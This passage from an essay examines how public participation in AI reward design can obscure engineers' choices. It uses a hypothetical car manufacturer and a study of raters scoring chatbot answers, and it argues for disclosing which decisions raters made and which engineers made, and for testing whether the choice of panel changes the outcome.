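Asking the public can also make a choice harder to contest. Suppose a manufacturer announces that 10,000 road users decided how its cars drive. The road users chose between clips, but engineers selected only daytime clips and left signalling out of the features. When a resident complains about how the cars behave at night, the manufacturer can answer that the public decided, even though the public never saw the engineers' decisions. If an engineer had tuned the reward by hand, they would at least have had to defend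 the number they chose.

Ali and colleagues' experiment shows how much researchers can still decide when they use a large panel. Participants rated chatbot answers on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, but the researchers chose those qualities and used keywords to select prompts about gender. They had a good reason to show everyone the same kind of material, since it made differences between groups of raters easier to see. But a company that trained a product this way could not claim that the participants had decided which qualities mattered.

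Defenders of participation can reply that leaving everything to engineers would not get the choice of clips examined either, so the manufacturer should describe its procedure honestly and extend it. The manufacturer could publish which decisions raters made and which engineers made. If a sensitivity test showed that adding night-time clips changed how the car drives after dark, it could show the panel both versions and ask which they prefer.

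Someone must still choose the panel that reviews these decisions, and a critic can ask who chose that person. These questions can stop if replacing the panel with another defensible group leaves the car's gaps and braking distances about the same, because the choice of panel then makes little difference. If the driving changes, the manufacturer should say which groups disagree and stop claiming that the public has decided.
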